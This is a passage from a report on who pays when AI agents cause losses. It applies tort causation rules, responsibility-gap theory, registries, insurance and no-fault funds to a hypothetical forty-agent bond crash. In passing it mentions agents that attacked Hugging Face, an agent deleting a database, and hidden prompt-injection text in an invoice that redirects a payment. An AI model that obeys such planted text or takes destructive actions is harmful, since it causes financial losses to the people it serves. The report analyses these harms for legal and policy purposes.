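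Each firm can argue that without its agent, the other 39 would still have sold $39 million and the price would have collapsed anyway. Separate owners would have had the same defence in the Hugging Face attack. At least 16 firms would have had to hold back to prevent the crash, so under the but-for test no single firm counts as a cause of the loss, even though the forty caused it together. Some firms may have a second defence, that they took reasonable care and their agents sold anyway. Courts have developed several rules that can defeat the first defence, but those rules do very little about the second.

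### Material contribution in English law

In *Bonnington Castings v Wardlaw* (1956), a steelworker developed lung disease from breathing silica dust. Some of the dust came from hammers, and nobody then knew how to control it. The rest came from grinders whose extraction pipes his employer had carelessly let clog. He couldn't prove that he would have stayed healthy without the grinder dust. The House of Lords still held the employer liable, because the grinder dust had made a "material contribution" to the disease, meaning a more than trivial one.

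The Privy Council in *Williams v The Bermuda Hospitals Board* (2016) applied the same reasoning to a hospital that was slow to treat a patient's appendicitis. The sepsis that damaged his heart and lungs developed over several hours, and the hospital was at fault for some of that time. The legal scholar Bailey notes that the judges treated the two cases as essentially similar, because in each a court could conclude that the exposure or delay as a whole caused the harm.

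The lawsuit closest to the example of the forty firms is *The Financial Conduct Authority v Arch Insurance (UK) Ltd and others* (2021), which concerned Covid-19 insurance claims. The policies covered businesses for losses from disease near their premises, typically within 25 miles. The insurers argued that the government would have imposed its restrictions even without the few local infections. The UK Supreme Court ruled that every infection in the country by the date of a restriction was an equally effective cause of it, so one local infection was enough. It accepted that a series of events can all cause a result even if none of them was individually necessary or sufficient. It gave the example, retold in the blog post *The law of causation*, of twenty people who push a bus over a cliff when thirteen could have done it.

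On that reasoning, each of the forty sales was a cause of the crash. But the UK Supreme Court was deciding what insurers had promised to cover. Nobody suggested that each infected person owed compensation to every closed shop. A negligence claim requires both a causal link and a reason to make the defendant pay.

According to Mishcon de Reya, the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's final statement sees "no reason in principle" why material contribution could not apply in negligence to AI harms when several parties have each breached a duty of care and contributed to a single harm. Bishop and Richards-Gaskin describe its example of two waste plants, one with only human staff and one using an AI system. Both carelessly discharge the same amount of waste into a river, and together they take the pollution above a threshold.

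The two-plant example, as described, doesn't quite need the rule. If neither plant's waste would have crossed the threshold alone, both were necessary for the harm, and the ordinary but-for test is enough. If one plant's waste would have crossed it alone, each plant was sufficient. With equal contributions, it takes at least three polluters before each can be neither necessary nor sufficient, so the forty firms fit the rule better than the two plants do.

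If all forty firms were careless, the fund could probably recover the full $80 million from any one of them, because such a collapse is a single loss that a court cannot divide by cause. That firm could then claim contributions from the others. If all forty were equally to blame and able to pay, each would ultimately pay $2 million.

In the lecture *Understanding Causation and Attribution of Responsibility*, the Australian judge Edelman (2015) argues that something should count as a cause of harm only if the harm would not have happened without it. On that view, none of the forty firms caused the crash, and a court would need some other ground for making one of them pay. Adopting the view may not change who pays, but judges would have to say openly that they were assigning responsibility for reasons of fairness.

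### Concurrent sufficient causes in American law

American courts have long held that if two carelessly lit fires merge and burn down a house, each person who lit one is liable, even if the other fire alone would have destroyed the house.

No single $1 million sale could have caused the crash, so the basic rule doesn't fit. The commentary to the Restatement (Third) of Torts extends the rule, using an example much like the bus. If three people carelessly lean on a car at the edge of a mountain and it goes over, each of them counts as a cause, even though the force of any two would have been enough.

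The legal scholar Richard Wright's test explains this result. Under this test, a defendant's act is a cause if it was a necessary element of a set of conditions that was sufficient for the harm. Sales by any 25 of the forty firms were enough to trigger the collapse, but sales by only 24 were not. Every firm passes the test because each was a necessary member of some group of 25.

The Restatement excludes trivial contributions in these cases. A firm whose agent had sold $10,000 of bonds would have a good chance of escaping liability on this ground. A firm whose agent had sold $1 million, or 2.5% of the total, probably would not, because a court that called its share trivial would have to call the other 39 shares trivial too.

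The amount each firm owes then depends on the state. The fund could collect all $80 million from one firm under joint and several liability, but only $2 million from each under several liability.

### When the claimant cannot identify the culprit

The fund knows who sold, but other rules are for claimants who know that somebody caused the whole harm and can't tell who. Suppose a single agent started the panic by posting a false report that the bond's issuer was bankrupt, and no log records which agent posted it.

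In *Summers v. Tice* (1948), two hunters carelessly fired towards a third, and a pellet hit him in the eye. He could not show whose gun it came from. California's Supreme Court made each hunter prove that the pellet was not his, and held both liable when neither could. This rule, called alternative liability, generally requires that every defendant was careless and that the claimant has sued everyone who might have caused the harm.

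If the fund met both conditions, any firm that could not clear itself would owe the full $80 million. The conditions are demanding. The rule would not apply if only 12 of the forty firms had been careless, because the false report might have come from one of the other 28. A court might also hesitate because each firm has only a 2.5% chance of being the culprit, while each hunter had roughly an even chance.

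English law reached a similar result for asbestos in *Fairchild v Glenhaven* (2002). Workers with mesothelioma, a cancer that asbestos causes, could not show which employer had exposed them to the fatal fibres. The House of Lords held that it was enough that an employer's breach had materially increased the risk. *FutureProof* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Mills & Reeve, reports that the Taskforce treats this test as separate from material contribution and thinks either could apply to AI harms where the but-for test is impractical.

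The award might be much smaller under *Fairchild*. In 2006 the House of Lords limited each employer's liability to its share of the risk. Parliament quickly reversed this for mesothelioma but left it in place for other harms, so each careless firm might owe about $2 million. A court could also refuse to extend *Fairchild* at all. Medical science could not trace the asbestos fibres, whereas a log is usually missing because somebody failed to keep it. Counting that failure against the firm responsible would be more natural.

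Market-share liability spreads the loss across an industry. In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), a woman alleged that she had developed a tumour because her mother took DES, a drug to prevent miscarriage, while pregnant with her. About 200 companies had made DES, and she could not identify the one whose pills her mother took. California's Supreme Court let her sue several of them if together they had sold a substantial share of the drug. Each would pay in proportion to its market share unless it proved that it could not have made the pills her mother took. If the same rule applied to the false report, the fund could recover up to $60 million by suing firms with 75% of the relevant market.

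Many American courts have declined to adopt the rule, and those that use it have mostly limited it to interchangeable products such as DES pills. Trading agents usually aren't interchangeable, because two firms may run the same model with different instructions, data and limits, so one may be much more likely than the other to post a false report. The rule would suit a case in which several vendors sold identical copies of a defective plug-in and the claimant couldn't find out whose copy failed.

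### Concerted action

If the forty firms had acted together, the fund would not need any of these rules, because each firm could owe the full $80 million. Under American law, someone who pursues a common plan to commit a wrong, or knowingly gives substantial help to the person who commits it, is liable for the result. If two drivers race on a public road and one of them hits a pedestrian, the other is liable too. English law similarly holds people jointly liable if they help to carry out a shared plan that turns out to involve a tort.

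However, companies do not share a plan merely because they do the same thing at the same time. The claimant in *Sindell* also argued that the drug companies had acted in concert by relying on each other's tests and marketing methods. The court rejected this argument because companies in most industries copy each other to some extent.

The result is less obvious if the agents planned together, for instance by exchanging messages about when to sell. The agents that attacked Hugging Face organised themselves, but a single company ran them all. If forty firms owned the agents, a court would have to decide whether an arrangement between programs was also an arrangement between firms that knew nothing of it. It probably would not be, because this kind of liability depends on what people knew and intended. A firm that read the messages and let its agent continue would be in a much weaker position.

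### Many careless firms, or none

All these rules relax the proof of causation, but nearly all still require that each firm that has to pay was careless or committed some other legal wrong. The number of careless firms therefore matters a great deal. Suppose a sensible check would have stopped an agent from selling when many other agents were selling. Some firms carelessly left the check out. The rest included it, but it failed for reasons they could not have discovered.

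| Careless firms | If all of them had taken care | Probable result in negligence |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | No sales and no crash | Each can owe $80 million, or $2 million after contributions |
| 20 | $20 million of sales and no crash | Each careless firm can owe $80 million, or $4 million after contributions |
| 10 | $30 million of sales and the same crash | Doubtful |
| 0 | Nothing changes | Nobody pays |

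The fund can attribute its $80 million loss to carelessness only if at least 16 firms were careless, because the other firms, at most 24, could not then have triggered the collapse on their own. In that case, the fund still can't attribute the loss to any particular firm, but the only remaining legal question is how to divide the liability.

With 10 careless firms, the fund would have lost the same amount even if everybody had been careful. The careless firms might still have to pay under the Restatement's rule, because it can apply even when the other sufficient cause was innocent, such as a fire started by lightning. An English court might be more reluctant to award damages that left the fund better off than if everybody had been careful.

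If no firm was careless, no one is liable under negligence law for the $80 million loss, and better evidence doesn't change that. This is the clearest form of the accountability gap. The rules for multiple causes were never meant to fill it. That would take strict liability, insurance or a compensation fund.

However, a court should look beyond the forty firms before accepting that nobody is at fault. If all their agents ran on the same model, one developer may have caused them to act alike, as with the GPT agents that crowded onto one road. A change to that model could have changed all forty decisions, so its developer might be a but-for cause even though no individual firm was. An exchange that could have paused trading after the first $10 million of sales might also be a but-for cause. The fund would still have to prove that the developer or the exchange had been careless, but it could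 use the ordinary test to prove causation.

### Whether the gap is one of principle

Some philosophers think that nobody can properly be responsible for what certain machines do, however good the records are. In 2004 Andreas Matthias described a "responsibility gap" for machines that learn. He argued that we hold people responsible for a machine because they can predict and control what it does. If the machine changes its behaviour through its own experience, its manufacturer and operator may no longer be able to do so, and blaming them would be unjust. In his view, society must then either give up such machines or accept that nobody is responsible for some of the harm they cause.

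The political theorist Dennis Thompson named the problem of many hands in 1980. He was writing about government, where so many officials contribute to a decision that it is hard to say, even in principle, who is morally responsible for it. In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) see the same difficulty in large groups of AI agents, where centralised oversight may be impossible.

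Matthias's gap can arise with one agent and one owner, because the owner lacks control over the agent. In the forty-firm crash, each owner might have perfect control over its own $1 million sale and still be unable to control the market. Limits on each agent would help with Matthias's problem, but the crash calls for limits on the whole group.

Matthias was also concerned mainly with whether blame is just, while a court hearing the fund's claim has to decide who should bear the loss. Negligence law doesn't require the defendant to have predicted the particular act. Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026), in *Law at the Speed of AI*, argue that an agent's unpredictability is part of the foreseeable risk, so a deployer cannot use it to deny foreseeability. Strict liability doesn't depend on blame. Even if Matthias is right that it may be unfair to blame the owner of a learning machine, it doesn't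 follow that making the owner pay for the harm is unfair.

### The Accountability Horizon theorem

Tibebu and Shemtaga (2026), in *The Accountability Horizon*, try to replace this debate with a proof. Their theorem, published in April 2026, concerns people and AI agents who influence each other in a loop. A doctor might review an AI's recommendation, for example, and feed the diagnosis back into the system. They set four conditions for dividing responsibility for an outcome among the participants:

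- **Attributability.** Participants can bear responsibility only if their actions changed the probability of the outcome.
- **Foreseeability.** A participant's share cannot exceed the probability of the outcome, given what that participant did and knew.
- **Non-vacuity.** At least one participant's share must reach some minimum.
- **Completeness.** The shares must add up to 100%.

They then measure each AI agent's autonomy by multiplying two fractions. One is how often the agent acts outside what its human supervisor would approve. The other is how much of the information in its beliefs is independent of the supervisor's. Call the lowest result among the AI agents in such loops Λ. Tibebu and Shemtaga argue that nobody in the loop can foresee certain of its outcomes with a probability above 1 − Λ. If the smallest loop has *n* members, their shares can total at most *n*(1 − Λ), which is less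 than 100% whenever

Λ > 1 − 1/*n*

This threshold is called the Accountability Horizon, and for a loop of three it is about 0.67. If Λ is 0.7, each of the three can bear at most 30% of the responsibility, so nobody bears the remaining 10%. More audits or oversight boards would not help, because the missing share depends on what participants could foresee. Transparency helps only if it reduces the agents' autonomy by letting supervisors see more of what the agents believe.

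Most of Tibebu and Shemtaga's examples fall below the threshold. Their hospital system scores 0.175. A trading system with ten people and eight agents scores 0.621, close to its limit of 0.667, and exceeds it only when they make its agents more autonomous. They also tested the formula on 3,000 randomly generated groups. They acknowledge that this test confirms the model is consistent but doesn't show that it describes real systems.

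The theorem doesn't cover the forty-firm crash. It applies only to loops that include at least one person, and the agents sold within a second with no person involved. It also assumes that feedback in the loop dies down until the group settles into a stable state, but in a crash, selling leads to more selling.

The threshold rises with the number of participants, from 0.67 for a loop of three to 0.9 for a loop of ten. Larger loops therefore make it easier to allocate all the responsibility, because each new participant can take on another share. This is close to the opposite of the problem of many hands, although a claimant might still struggle to find and sue every participant.

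The theorem has little bearing on legal liability, mainly because of its foreseeability condition. A driver who runs a red light may have only a 1% chance of hitting someone. Under the condition, that driver could bear at most 1% of the responsibility for the injury, and 99% would belong to nobody, even though no AI was involved. Courts, however, can hold the driver liable for the full damages if the risk was foreseeable enough to require care. Tibebu and Shemtaga avoid the problem below their threshold only by assuming that the participants' probabilities add up to at least 100%.

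A step in the proof is also doubtful. Tibebu and Shemtaga show that participants have limited information about what the autonomous agents will do, and conclude that the probability they can assign to the outcome is limited too. But someone with no inside information can still predict a nearly certain outcome. If forty very autonomous agents crashed the market every week, everyone involved could foresee the next crash.

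Even if the theorem is right, the law still has several options, most of which Tibebu and Shemtaga discuss. A legislature could limit the agents' autonomy, accept that some responsibility stays unassigned, or make one overseer responsible for the outcome regardless of what that person caused or foresaw. It could also hold the group responsible, which removes the impossibility because the group as a whole certainly caused the outcome. Tibebu and Shemtaga cite joint and several liability as a precedent for distributing responsibility this way. The theorem is therefore better read as a reason to appoint a responsible person than as proof that there can't be one.

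### Appointing someone to answer

The law often holds someone liable without establishing who was to blame. In England, a private parking company can often recover an unpaid charge from a car's registered keeper if nobody identifies the driver. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025) takes a similar approach to AI. It treats personhood as a bundle of rights and responsibilities that a society can assign because it is useful, without first settling what an AI is. Its main precedent is maritime law, where a claimant can sue a ship itself. If the distant owner does not appear, a court can have the ship sold to pay the judgment. The paper suggests that courts could likewise seize an AI agent's operating funds, which would be most useful when the agent pays its own server costs and has outlived its owner.

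Such a claim can recover only what the agent holds. A ship is usually valuable, but an agent that holds very little money can cause a large loss. In the crash, the forty agents received at most $40 million for their bonds, so seizing all of it would cover no more than half of the fund's loss.

The law could also treat a group of agents like a firm. Tomašev and colleagues compare groups of AI agents to corporations, which can do things no single member could and can have aims that differ from their members' aims. They use the comparison to argue for safety measures aimed at the whole group, but it could also support liability. It fits the agents that attacked Hugging Face fairly well, since they had organisers, recruiters and shared projects. Calling the forty trading agents a firm would be a legal fiction, because they belonged to competitors and simply reacted to the same news.

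A legislature using this fiction would have to choose which kind of firm it meant. Each partner in an ordinary partnership can be liable for all the firm's debts, while shareholders in a company normally lose only what they invested, and creditors can claim only what the company owns.

The operator of the exchange or marketplace is often a better choice, because it sees every order and can stop trading. American stock exchanges already pause trading after large falls. Tomašev and colleagues similarly propose four layers of protection, starting with market design, followed by safeguards in each agent, monitoring and regulation. Their proposals include keeping agent markets separate from real financial systems and having a person check agents' actions before they affect the outside world.

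Making the operator liable would give it a strong reason to install such controls. Current practice is less generous to victims. When technical failures disrupted trading in Facebook's shares on their first day in 2012, Nasdaq's rules sharply limited what it owed its members. Nasdaq later set up a scheme to pay them up to $62 million, which was less than a single bank's loss by some estimates.

The table shows what each approach could cost one of the forty firms if that firm had taken every reasonable precaution, assuming the new rule applies without proof of fault.

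| Who must answer | What the fund can recover | Cost to one careful firm |
|---|---|---|
| Every firm, for the whole loss | $80 million, if enough firms can pay | $2 million, or up to $80 million if no other firm can pay |
| Every firm, for an equal share | $80 million, if all can pay | $2 million |
| The agents' own accounts | At most $40 million | Up to $1 million |
| A group with limited liability, to which each firm has contributed $500,000 | $20 million | $500,000 |
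| The exchange | $80 million, if it can pay | About $100,000 a year in higher fees, if a crash happens once every 20 years |

The first rule is the best for the fund and by far the harshest for the firm, which could be ruined by a $1 million sale that made no difference to the outcome. The exchange can spread the cost much more evenly. But if every firm pays the same fee whatever its agent does, none has much reason to install the check that would have stopped its agent from selling. The exchange would need to charge firms more for risky agents, or recover some of its payment from careless firms.

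The case for operator liability depends on the operator having real control. Agents also communicate through open protocols, which are published rules for exchanging messages. The organisation that wrote a protocol may have no way to see or stop those messages. Making it liable for a crash would hold it responsible for how others used its rules, and volunteers would probably stop publishing protocols. It makes more sense to hold the company that runs the server carrying the messages liable, if it can block them.

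In November 2026, Blycha and colleagues proposed a broader system, the Autonomy Under Law Architecture. A registry would tie each AI agent to one or more identified people or companies. A machine-readable legal document, cryptographically attached to the agent, would set out its authority, and software would check the agent's actions against that document as it acts. The responsible person could revoke the authority, and organisations would admit only registered agents to their systems. Blycha and colleagues argue that existing protocols can show that an agent had technical permission to act, but not who bears legal responsibility for it. They call this the "legal attribution gap".

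The registry would help most with the false report, where the fund needs to know whose agent posted it. For the crash, it would only give the fund forty names it already has. Checking each sale separately might not prevent the crash either, because a $1 million sale is well within each agent's authority. Somebody would have to write a rule for the combined sales and give the software access to other firms' orders.

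Registration also doesn't decide how much the named person owes. Blycha and colleagues leave open whether deployers should be strictly liable, and warn that strict liability without a practical way to manage and insure the risk would discourage the use of agents. This danger is greater for small firms. A large bank could read every update to its agents' legal documents and pay for a loss if something went wrong. A five-person firm that rents its agent from a builder might be the registered person for software that it can't inspect and can only switch off. Registering the builder as well would be fairer, if the law also specified how the two should share the loss.

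## Insurance and compensation funds

A five-person firm listed in a registry as responsible for an agent may still be unable to pay for the harm the agent causes. Suppose the firm has $2 million in assets, and its agent has a 1% chance each year of causing outsiders a $10 million loss. The expected harm is $100,000 a year, but the firm cannot lose more than it owns, so its expected payment is only $20,000 a year, and the victims bear the other $80,000.

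Lawyers call such a firm judgment-proof. It also has too little reason to be careful. If a safeguard costing $30,000 a year would halve the chance of the loss, it would prevent $50,000 of expected harm but cut the firm's own expected loss by only $10,000. Stricter liability would not change this, because the firm already stands to lose everything it has.

Insurance can correct the incentive. An insurer that covers the whole $10 million must charge at least $100,000 a year, or $50,000 if the firm installs the safeguard. Spending $30,000 on the safeguard therefore saves the firm $50,000 in premiums. This works only if the insurer checks that the firm has installed it. The firm also has little reason to buy the policy, since it would pay $100,000 to avoid an expected cost of $20,000.

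### What existing policies cover

Until recently, most business policies did not mention AI, so insurers covered many AI losses by default. Coverage lawyers call this "silent AI" (Lyons 2026, *Arising Out of AI?*), and it is ending. In January 2026, the Insurance Services Office, which drafts standard wording for American insurers, introduced three optional exclusions for general liability and product liability policies. The broadest, CG 40 47, excludes bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury (which includes defamation) arising out of generative AI (Independent Agent, *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*).

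The product liability form, Insurance Services Office's *Exclusion* (2025), defines generative AI broadly, as a machine-based system that is trained on data and can create "content or responses", including code. An agent built on a language model fits this definition even if the harmful act is a deletion, because the model produced the command to delete. Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) quotes a coverage lawyer who sees more and more insurers asking state regulators for permission to use the forms.

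These exclusions could leave a business uninsured if an agent controlling its heating system causes a fire. They make little difference to the client's $400,000 loss, because general liability policies do not usually cover purely financial loss.

The accounting firm's professional liability policy, also called errors and omissions cover, is the most likely to pay. It covers claims that careless work cost a client money, such as one over the misread invoice, but the insurer may refuse to pay if the firm is liable only because it guaranteed a result. The policy may also exclude AI. The insurer W. R. Berkley has written an exclusion for professional and directors' policies that covers "any actual or alleged use, deployment, or development" of AI, as quoted in National Law Review's *The Continued Proliferation of AI Exclusions*. A firm that accepted this exclusion would probably have no cover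 for its bill-paying agent. Francis-Pike, Dias and Donovan, writing for the law firm Slaughter and May, report that some insurers add clauses restoring cover under defined conditions.

Cyber policies usually require a security event, such as a break-in. An agent that misreads an invoice is using access the firm deliberately gave it, so its mistake may not count as one. Claims Journal's *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (2026) reports that insurers including QBE, Beazley and MSIG are reviewing their wording, mostly to clarify how it applies to AI. QBE says it still covers an AI-related event that leads to a conventional cyber incident. But if an agent working as designed makes a costly decision, some insurers may consider the loss outside cyber cover. PocketOS would have needed a policy that also covered accidental system failures, as some do.

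If hidden text in an invoice redirects a payment, the firm could argue that the fraudster broke into its computer system. Leung, Zhang and colleagues consider it unclear whether prompt injection counts as "unauthorized access to a Computer System" under cyber policies (*The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk*, 2026).

Crime policies raise a similar question, and American courts have decided some close cases. In *Taylor & Lieberman v. Federal Insurance* (2017), a fraudster used a client's hijacked email account to instruct an accounting firm to wire the client's money abroad. A federal appeals court held that the firm's crime policy did not cover the loss, because sending an email was not an unauthorised entry into the firm's computers and the instructions in it were nothing like malicious code. In *Medidata v. Federal Insurance* (2018), another appeals court held that the policy did cover the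 loss where fraudsters had manipulated how a company's email system displayed the sender. Hidden text falls between the two cases because it is ordinary language, like the emails to the accounting firm, but manipulates software rather than a person. Many crime policies also separately cover payments induced by deception, often with a low limit and wording that assumes the fraudster deceived an employee.

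| The accounting firm's policy | Agent misread the invoice | Hidden text redirected the payment |
|---|---|---|
| General liability | No, because the loss is purely financial | No, for the same reason |
| Professional liability | Probably, if the firm was careless and the policy has no AI exclusion | Probably, unless it excludes AI or stolen client funds |
| Cyber | Probably not | Unsettled |
| Crime | No, because there was no crime | Unsettled, and the limit may be far below $400,000 |

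Insurance executives disagree about how far the exclusions should go. Evan Greenberg, chief executive of the insurer Chubb, said in October 2026 that casualty underwriters had not taken AI liability into account, and he expects both exclusions and separate AI policies (Hemenway (2026), in *Chubb CEO Greenberg*). John Doyle, who runs the insurance broker Marsh, warned that a broad exclusion could create "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini (2026), in *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*). Lyons expects a new round of lawsuits over what "arising out of" AI means. If an employee pays the wrong invoice after reading an AI summary, for instance, the insurer and the policyholder would each have a case.

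### Policies written for AI

A few companies sell the AI cover that other insurers are removing. Munich Re has insured companies since 2018 against models that perform worse than promised. Armilla, backed by underwriters at Lloyd's of London, covers a wider range of AI liability. Before its launch, Testudo announced terms that included third parties' financial losses from careless errors in AI output, which could cover the client's claim against the accounting firm. Testudo's policy is claims-made, so the client would have to bring the claim while the policy was in force.

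Testudo would not insure developers, or companies that customise a model to build a product. The accounting firm could therefore buy this policy but the application builder could not, although the builder might have its own professional cover. Testudo also promised not to require long audits. By contrast, Harbor, a start-up that raised $10 million in October 2026, would monitor every agent a company runs, block bad actions and insure the remaining risk, according to Insurance Business' *AI exclusions are spreading* (2026). Monitoring gives the insurer a better idea of the risk. It may also prevent the loss, but only if Harbor's software detects a bad payment that the agent misses.

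Insurers' advertising is a poor guide to what these policies pay. Leung and colleagues compared 55 kinds of AI threat with 26 products, policy types and exclusions. They stress that they recorded insurers' public claims, not contract wording.

### Scarce data and correlated losses

Insurers normally set prices from past claims, and agents have produced few. In *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), Trout, Koyejo and colleagues argue that waiting for more claims will not help, because the length of task an agent can complete doubles roughly every four months, so old claims soon become a poor guide. They propose basing prices partly on tests of the agent itself, much as cyber insurers use trial break-ins. That seems right for an error by a single agent, such as a misread invoice. It works less well for groups of agents, since Srinivasan and colleagues found that a team can be far less safe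 than tests of a single agent suggest.

Correlated losses are a harder problem. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 accounting firms, each with a 1% chance per year of a $400,000 loss. If the losses are independent, the insurer can expect about ten claims a year, costing $4 million. It will have at most 20 claims in more than 99 years out of 100, so $8 million is almost always enough. Now suppose all the firms' agents run on one model, and the only danger is a flaw that has a 1% chance per year of appearing and makes every agent fail in the same year. The expected cost is still $4 million a year, but when the flaw appears the insurer owes $400 million.

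More than 80% of deployments depend on three model providers, according to Trout and colleagues. Kevin Kalinich of the broker Aon has said that insurers may be able to absorb a very large loss at one company, but cannot readily price a provider's mistake that hits many of their customers at once. Although Trout works for a company that sells AI insurance, Trout and colleagues advise insurers to exclude failures of upstream model providers for now. A firm could therefore buy a policy for its agent and find that it doesn't cover a provider failure that also hits thousands of other firms.

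### The Price-Anderson scheme for nuclear accidents

The United States faced a similar problem with nuclear power in the 1950s. Private insurers would cover only a small part of a possible disaster, and companies would not build reactors without more. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 combined $60 million of private insurance with up to $500 million from the government, and capped liability at the total. Congress later replaced most of the government's share with money from the industry. For a large commercial reactor, the scheme now has these layers:

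1. **The operator's own insurance.** Each site must carry $500 million of liability cover.
2. **A shared pool.** If an accident costs more, every operator in the country must contribute up to about $158 million for each of its reactors. They pay only after an accident, in yearly instalments. With about 95 reactors, this adds roughly $15 billion.
3. **A cap and the state.** Liability ends at about $15.5 billion, apart from a surcharge. Above that, Congress has promised to take whatever action it considers necessary to compensate the public, which is a commitment to act but not a guaranteed sum.

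The insurance covers anyone liable for the accident, including suppliers, so victims can claim without first identifying which company was responsible. In an "extraordinary nuclear occurrence", operators must also give up the defence that they took reasonable care. Regulators decided that the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island did not meet that standard, but insurers still paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs, including living expenses for evacuees. No accident has ever required money from the shared pool.

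The pool gives each operator a reason to care how the others behave. After Three Mile Island, the nuclear industry founded an institute that inspects its members' plants. The cap weakens that incentive because no operator has to pay for damage above it, so critics call it a subsidy.

*Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, the 2024 proposal for capped strict liability, would apply this model to AI developers. Trout and colleagues suggest a mutual insurer owned by frontier developers, catastrophe bonds (whose investors lose their money if a specified disaster happens) and government backing.

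Suppose five developers each carried $1 billion of insurance and promised up to $5 billion more after a disaster caused by any of them. The victims of one developer's model could then claim up to $26 billion, about a quarter of the $100 billion in direct damage that Trout and colleagues consider in their worst case. Five contributors are also much less reliable than the owners of 95 reactors. A disaster that led customers to abandon AI would reduce all five companies' income just when they had to pay, and a foreign developer of an open model might never have joined the scheme.

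A nuclear accident also has an obvious location, so it can be traced to one operator. A developers' pool could similarly assign harm to one member if a single company's model caused it, as in the Hugging Face attack. If agents from several companies caused the harm together, the statute would have to let the pool pay without first assigning the harm to a member.

### Compulsory insurance

The firm with $2 million has little reason to buy full cover, so a legislature could require it to, as most require drivers to have insurance. *Insuring emerging risks from AI* (Weil, Pistillo and colleagues, 2024) proposes this for certain uses of AI, combined with strict liability for some harms. It would be sensible to start with every business that lets an agent move other people's money, because the possible loss is easy to estimate from the account balances.

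If the law required only $2 million of cover, the firm's victims could collect at most $4 million of their $10 million loss, even after taking everything it owned. If the law required the full $10 million and no insurer would sell it, the requirement would effectively ban small firms from using agents. Regulators would have to decide whether compulsory policies could exclude failures of the underlying model. Allowing the exclusion would leave a large gap in victims' protection, but forbidding it could drive insurers out of the market unless the state shared the risk.

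Liability insurance, even when compulsory, pays only if the policyholder is legally liable. It protects victims when the liable party lacks the money to compensate them, but not when no one is liable.

British motor insurers jointly fund the Motor Insurers' Bureau, which compensates people injured by uninsured or untraceable drivers. A similar body for AI agents could pay the pension fund if a careless firm's agent had posted the false report about the bond and no log showed which firm's it was. It would not pay for the crash in which all forty firms had been careful, because the Bureau generally pays only if the untraceable driver would have been liable.

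### No-fault funds

A no-fault fund has to establish only that the harm occurred and belongs to a category it covers. ARI gives two main examples. The National Vaccine Injury Compensation Program, funded by a tax on vaccines, has paid more than $4 billion since the 1980s. It presumes that the vaccine caused any injury that is on an official list and appears within a set time. The Oil Spill Liability Trust Fund pays victims when the polluter cannot or will not, then tries to recover the money from the polluter. It can also pay when nobody knows where the oil came from.

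The oil fund is the more useful model for agents because it covers some purely financial losses. Under the Oil Pollution Act, a hotel can claim for lost profits when oil ruins a beach it does not own. No such statute covered the businesses near the Aliso Canyon gas leak, and they recovered nothing in negligence for similar losses. A fund for AI agents could likewise cover the $400,000 without changing the economic loss rule.

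ARI suggests starting with a pilot, for example for unauthorised transactions by financial agents above a minimum amount. But using the word "unauthorised" would be a mistake, because it would bring back the dispute that makes payment law so uncertain for agents. A better test would be whether the money went to someone the payer did not owe. The fund should also pay only what the victim cannot recover from the recipient. Otherwise two dishonest companies could fake a mistake and share the proceeds.

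The report identifies three further difficulties:

- **Little loss data.** If agents misdirect $1 in every $10,000 and victims recover half of it elsewhere, the fund needs $20 from each $400,000 payment. If the true figure is $1 in every $1,000, it needs $200, and a fund that charged $20 would soon run out of money.
- **Adverse selection.** If joining is voluntary, the companies with the safest agents will leave to avoid paying for the others. Contributions would then rise and more companies would leave. Making membership compulsory solves this.
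- **Moral hazard.** A flat levy would weaken the incentive to prevent losses, just as a flat exchange fee would. The fund could instead charge more for an agent that can pay new suppliers without approval, and pursue careless companies as the oil fund pursues polluters.

Who pays into a fund also affects safety. A levy on developers is cheap to collect and would encourage them to fix their models, but it would miss open models from abroad and give deployers no reason to limit what their agents can spend. A levy on each payment would reach every deployer, including those using open models, though banks would have to know which payments came from agents. Combining the two seems best, with developers paying more if their models cause more losses.

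### Paying without a culprit

The table applies these arrangements to the forty trading firms, where a pension fund lost $80 million.

| Source of money | One careless firm caused the loss, but nobody can identify it | No firm was careless |
|---|---|---|
| Liability insurance, voluntary or compulsory | Only if a court makes firms pay without that proof | No |
| A body like the Motor Insurers' Bureau | Yes | No |
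| A shared industry pool | Only if its rules do not require a responsible member | Only if its rules require neither fault nor a responsible member |
| A no-fault fund | Yes, if it covers this kind of loss | Yes, if it covers this kind of loss |

A no-fault fund is the most direct way to pay for an emergent failure, and an industry pool could do the same only by adopting a similar no-fault rule. But a crash is one of the hardest losses for either to cover. Investors lose money every day without any failure, and anyone who bought the bonds cheaply during the crash made a profit. An administrator would have to decide how much of the $80 million loss came from the agents and how much from the bad news they reacted to. Verifying that a payment reached the wrong account or that an agent deleted a database is far easier, so a fund would probably cover those losses first.
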